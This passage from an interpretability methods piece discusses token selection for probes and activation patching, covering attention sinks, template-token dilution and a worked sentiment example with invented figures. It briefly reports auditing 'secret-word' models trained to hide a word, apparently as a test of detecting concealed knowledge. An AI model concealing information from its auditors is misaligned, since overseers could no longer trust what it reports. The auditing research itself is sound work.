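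The secret-word models provide the best case for looking beyond content words. The text at template and user tokens is the same whether a model is hiding "moon", "ship" or "snow", but the explanations at those tokens included the right word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and one of the wrong words at no more than 2.8 per cent. The secret word appears nowhere in those prompts, so a search for content words that express the concept would have found none.

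### When leaving tokens out is the right choice

Including every token also carries risks, most clearly from attention sinks. On ten of the fourteen combinations, relevant explanations were uncommon enough for the choice of position to matter. In seven of these ten, the token ranked first by the best single signal never gave a relevant explanation in any conversation. In five of those seven, the signal was one that tends to favor tokens with massive activations or tokens where all the heads attend to the same place. An auditor who had time to read only one explanation would have read one from a sink every time. The same signals had respectable AUROC scores, because one bad position among thousands barely affects an average.

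Massive activations can also mislead a concept direction. Suppose the direction has a weight of just 0.01 on a channel with a spike of 3,818. The spike adds about 38 to the concept activation, while "hates" scores only 2. With maximum pooling, the token with the spike would determine the score of every text, whatever its topic. In a heatmap, it would be so bright that "hates" and the comma would look equally blank. Sadeghi and Becker left special tokens out of their comparison, so the beginning-of-sequence token can't have caused this problem there. Avoiding the problem is a good reason to exclude special tokens.

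Tokens without a spike can also interfere with a probe. Bajwa and Poesio removed template tokens from the data for their high-stakes probes, because these made up 53 per cent of the tokens in a training example, were identical in both classes and diluted the signal. Dilution can affect how a probe ranks messages because the template has a fixed length, so it lowers the average score of a short message more than that of a long one. If the template made up 53 per cent of every example and always scored 0, every average would shrink by the same proportion and the ranking would stay the same. But suppose the template is 30 tokens that score 0. A high-stakes message of 20 tokens that score 1 then averages 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4, and a low-stakes message of 120 tokens that score 0.5 averages 60 ÷ 150 = 0.4. Without the template, the averages are 1 and 0.5, and the probe can separate them.

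This is a sound argument for leaving template tokens out of an average, but a weaker one for concluding that they hold no information, because a template token after the message can still hold information about it. Bajwa and Poesio don't report how well a separate probe on the later template tokens would have done. Treating those tokens as a separate group would avoid the dilution without discarding them.

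Filtering is therefore safest when researchers measure the tokens first and have a reason for removing each type. They can remove a token whose vector is the same in every text, but they shouldn't remove a comma just because it is a comma.

### Checking one sentence

The following procedure uses the text "John hates parties, as everyone knows. He has been invited to a gala and feels very", after which the model should prefer "nervous" to "excited". The comparison text changes only "hates" to "loves", so any difference at a later position must come from that word. The usual continuation, "and avoids them whenever possible", would be a poor choice because "avoids" also expresses dislike.

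1. Save the vectors for every position at several layers, including the beginning-of-sequence token and all punctuation. Record each vector's length and the attention that it receives from later positions.
2. Write many more pairs of the same form with different names, verbs and activities. Train a separate probe at each position to tell positive pairs from negative ones, and test it on verbs that weren't in the training data. Repeat with shuffled labels as a control.
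3. Replace the vector at one position with its counterpart from the "loves" text, and let the rest of the model run normally. Do the same for groups of positions.

To measure the effect of a patch, let $m$ be the logit for "excited" minus the logit for "nervous":

$$\text{effect} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hates}}}{m_{\text{loves}} - m_{\text{hates}}}$$

If $m$ is −3 in the original text and +3 in the comparison, a patch that raises it to −1.2 has an effect of 1.8 ÷ 6, or 30 per cent. The results at one middle layer might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

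| Position | Vector length | Attention received | Probe accuracy | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of sequence | 3,800 | 45% | 50% | 0% |
| "hates" | 90 | 3% | 100% | 25% |
| "parties" | 95 | 2% | 96% | 5% |
| Comma | 85 | 6% | 97% | 30% |
| "as" | 90 | 2% | 94% | 2% |
| First full stop | 88 | 5% | 95% | 15% |

The beginning-of-sequence token has by far the longest vector and receives the most attention, but a probe there does no better than guessing and patching it changes nothing. It is an attention sink and could safely be left out of a heatmap or an average. At "as", a probe can read the sentiment almost perfectly, yet the model makes little use of the information at that position. The comma has a vector of ordinary length and receives modest attention, but patching it has the largest effect in the table. A study limited to "hates" and "parties" would have missed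 both the comma and the full stop.

The effects of patching single positions shouldn't be added, since one position can make up for a change at another. For example, patching the two words together might have an effect of 32 per cent, patching the two punctuation marks 50 per cent, and patching all four 85 per cent. The remaining 15 per cent would have to come from positions outside the group, so the next step would be to search the words after the comma and the start of the second sentence.

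We can't tell from the table whether the comma holds John's dislike or only a negative mood. One test is to add a second person to both texts ("Mary loves parties, as everyone knows") and patch the comma after Mary's clause with the same comma from a text where she hates them. If this changes the prediction for John as much as patching his own comma does, the model is using a general mood. If it changes only the prediction for a question about Mary, the comma also holds whose feeling it is.

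The comma may matter only because it comes right after the clause. Patching "and" in "John hates parties and everyone knows" would test this. If the effect were again close to 30 per cent, filtering for punctuation would be as poor a way to find summaries as filtering for content words.
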